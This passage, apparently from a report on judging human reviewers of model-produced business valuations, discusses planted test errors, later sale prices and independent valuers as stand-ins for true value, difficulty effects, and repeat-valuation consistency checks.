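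Frequent tests can change how people search even when the planted items look real. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding test images raised the detection rate in the ordinary images from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the test images. A catch rate measured during frequent testing may therefore overstate the rate in ordinary work. A firm that plants only broken balance sheets may also train its reviewers to look mainly for those.

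A firm can limit these effects by basing planted errors on real past ones, using them sparingly and not announcing when they will appear. It must also make sure that no planted error reaches a client. A weather service should run such tests on archived forecasts, because a planted error in a live warning could put people in danger.

### Substitutes for the true value of a company

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer notices a known fault, but not whether a new discount rate brought the valuation closer to the true value. A firm has to use a substitute for the true value to judge that.

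A later sale price is the most direct check on a business valuation. MSCI's *When Buyout Marks Meet the Market* (2026) compares sale prices from 2012 to 2025 with the values that buyout funds had reported for the companies they owned.

| Valuation used | Companies sold for more | Median gap when sold for more | Median gap when sold for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the sale | Just under 75% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
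| One quarter earlier | 82% | 25.7% | 4.4% |

The fund managers' valuations probably improved so much in three months mainly because, by the quarter of the sale, the managers often knew roughly what the buyer would pay. A fair test needs a valuation from before the sale talks began.

Even the earlier valuations are an imperfect test. Most were too low, so a reviewer who raised every valuation by 10% would seem skilled without knowing anything about the companies. Owners also choose which companies to sell and when, so the companies that sell may not resemble the rest. Among the most profitable investments, 88% sold for more than the earlier valuation, compared with 67% of the weakest.

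A reviewer's measured performance also depends on the difficulty of the cases. When *What Makes a Peer?* compared a machine-learning model's valuations with recorded deals, the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 2.5 times as large for the smallest tenth of companies as for the best-predicted tenth. A reviewer who handles mostly small companies would therefore look worse than an equally good colleague who handles mid-sized ones.

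The record for property is larger and more regular. *Valuation and Sale Price Comparison Analysis* (Kakka and Vargas, 2026) compared 2,018 sales in 2025 with earlier professional valuations, adjusted for market movements. Weighted by value, the average gap in either direction was 7.6%, compared with a ten-year average of 9.5%. Business valuers should probably expect larger gaps, because companies are harder to compare than buildings.

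As the market changed, properties went from selling for an average of 6.4% more than their valuations in 2021 to 3.8% less in 2023. A reviewer who cut every valuation by 5% would have increased the average bias in 2021 and reduced it in 2023. A firm should therefore judge its reviewers over both rising and falling markets.

When there is no sale, a firm can ask independent valuers to value the company without seeing the model's output, then check whether review moved the model's figure towards theirs. This is quicker than waiting for a buyer, but valuers often disagree widely, so the firm needs to use several of them and compare results across many companies. The valuers may also share a mistaken habit, and a reviewer can then score well by choosing the usual figure even if it is wrong.

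Agreement means even less if everyone has seen the same AI output. In the study by Dong and colleagues, a measure of agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign of more consistent judgment, and the experts' accuracy did improve, but agreement would also rise if the experts had all moved towards the AI's scores.

Having a reviewer value the same firm twice tests consistency. A manager can give the reviewer the same accounts some months apart, with the firm's name removed. If next year's cash flow is 10.2 million dollars and growth is 2% a year, raising the discount rate from 8% the first time to 9.5% the second lowers the value from 170 million to 136 million dollars. At least one of those values must be wrong. Matching values don't show that the reviewer is accurate, and they may not show consistency either, because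 the reviewer may remember the first answer.

A company's valuations over several years contain more information than a single valuation, but a steady series isn't necessarily accurate. *Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity* found that a company's past valuations helped predict how the investment would turn out, beyond what the latest valuation showed. Investments tended to do worse later if their valuations had often gone without an update or had often been reduced. A reviewer who keeps approving last quarter's figure would look consistent while missing a company's decline.
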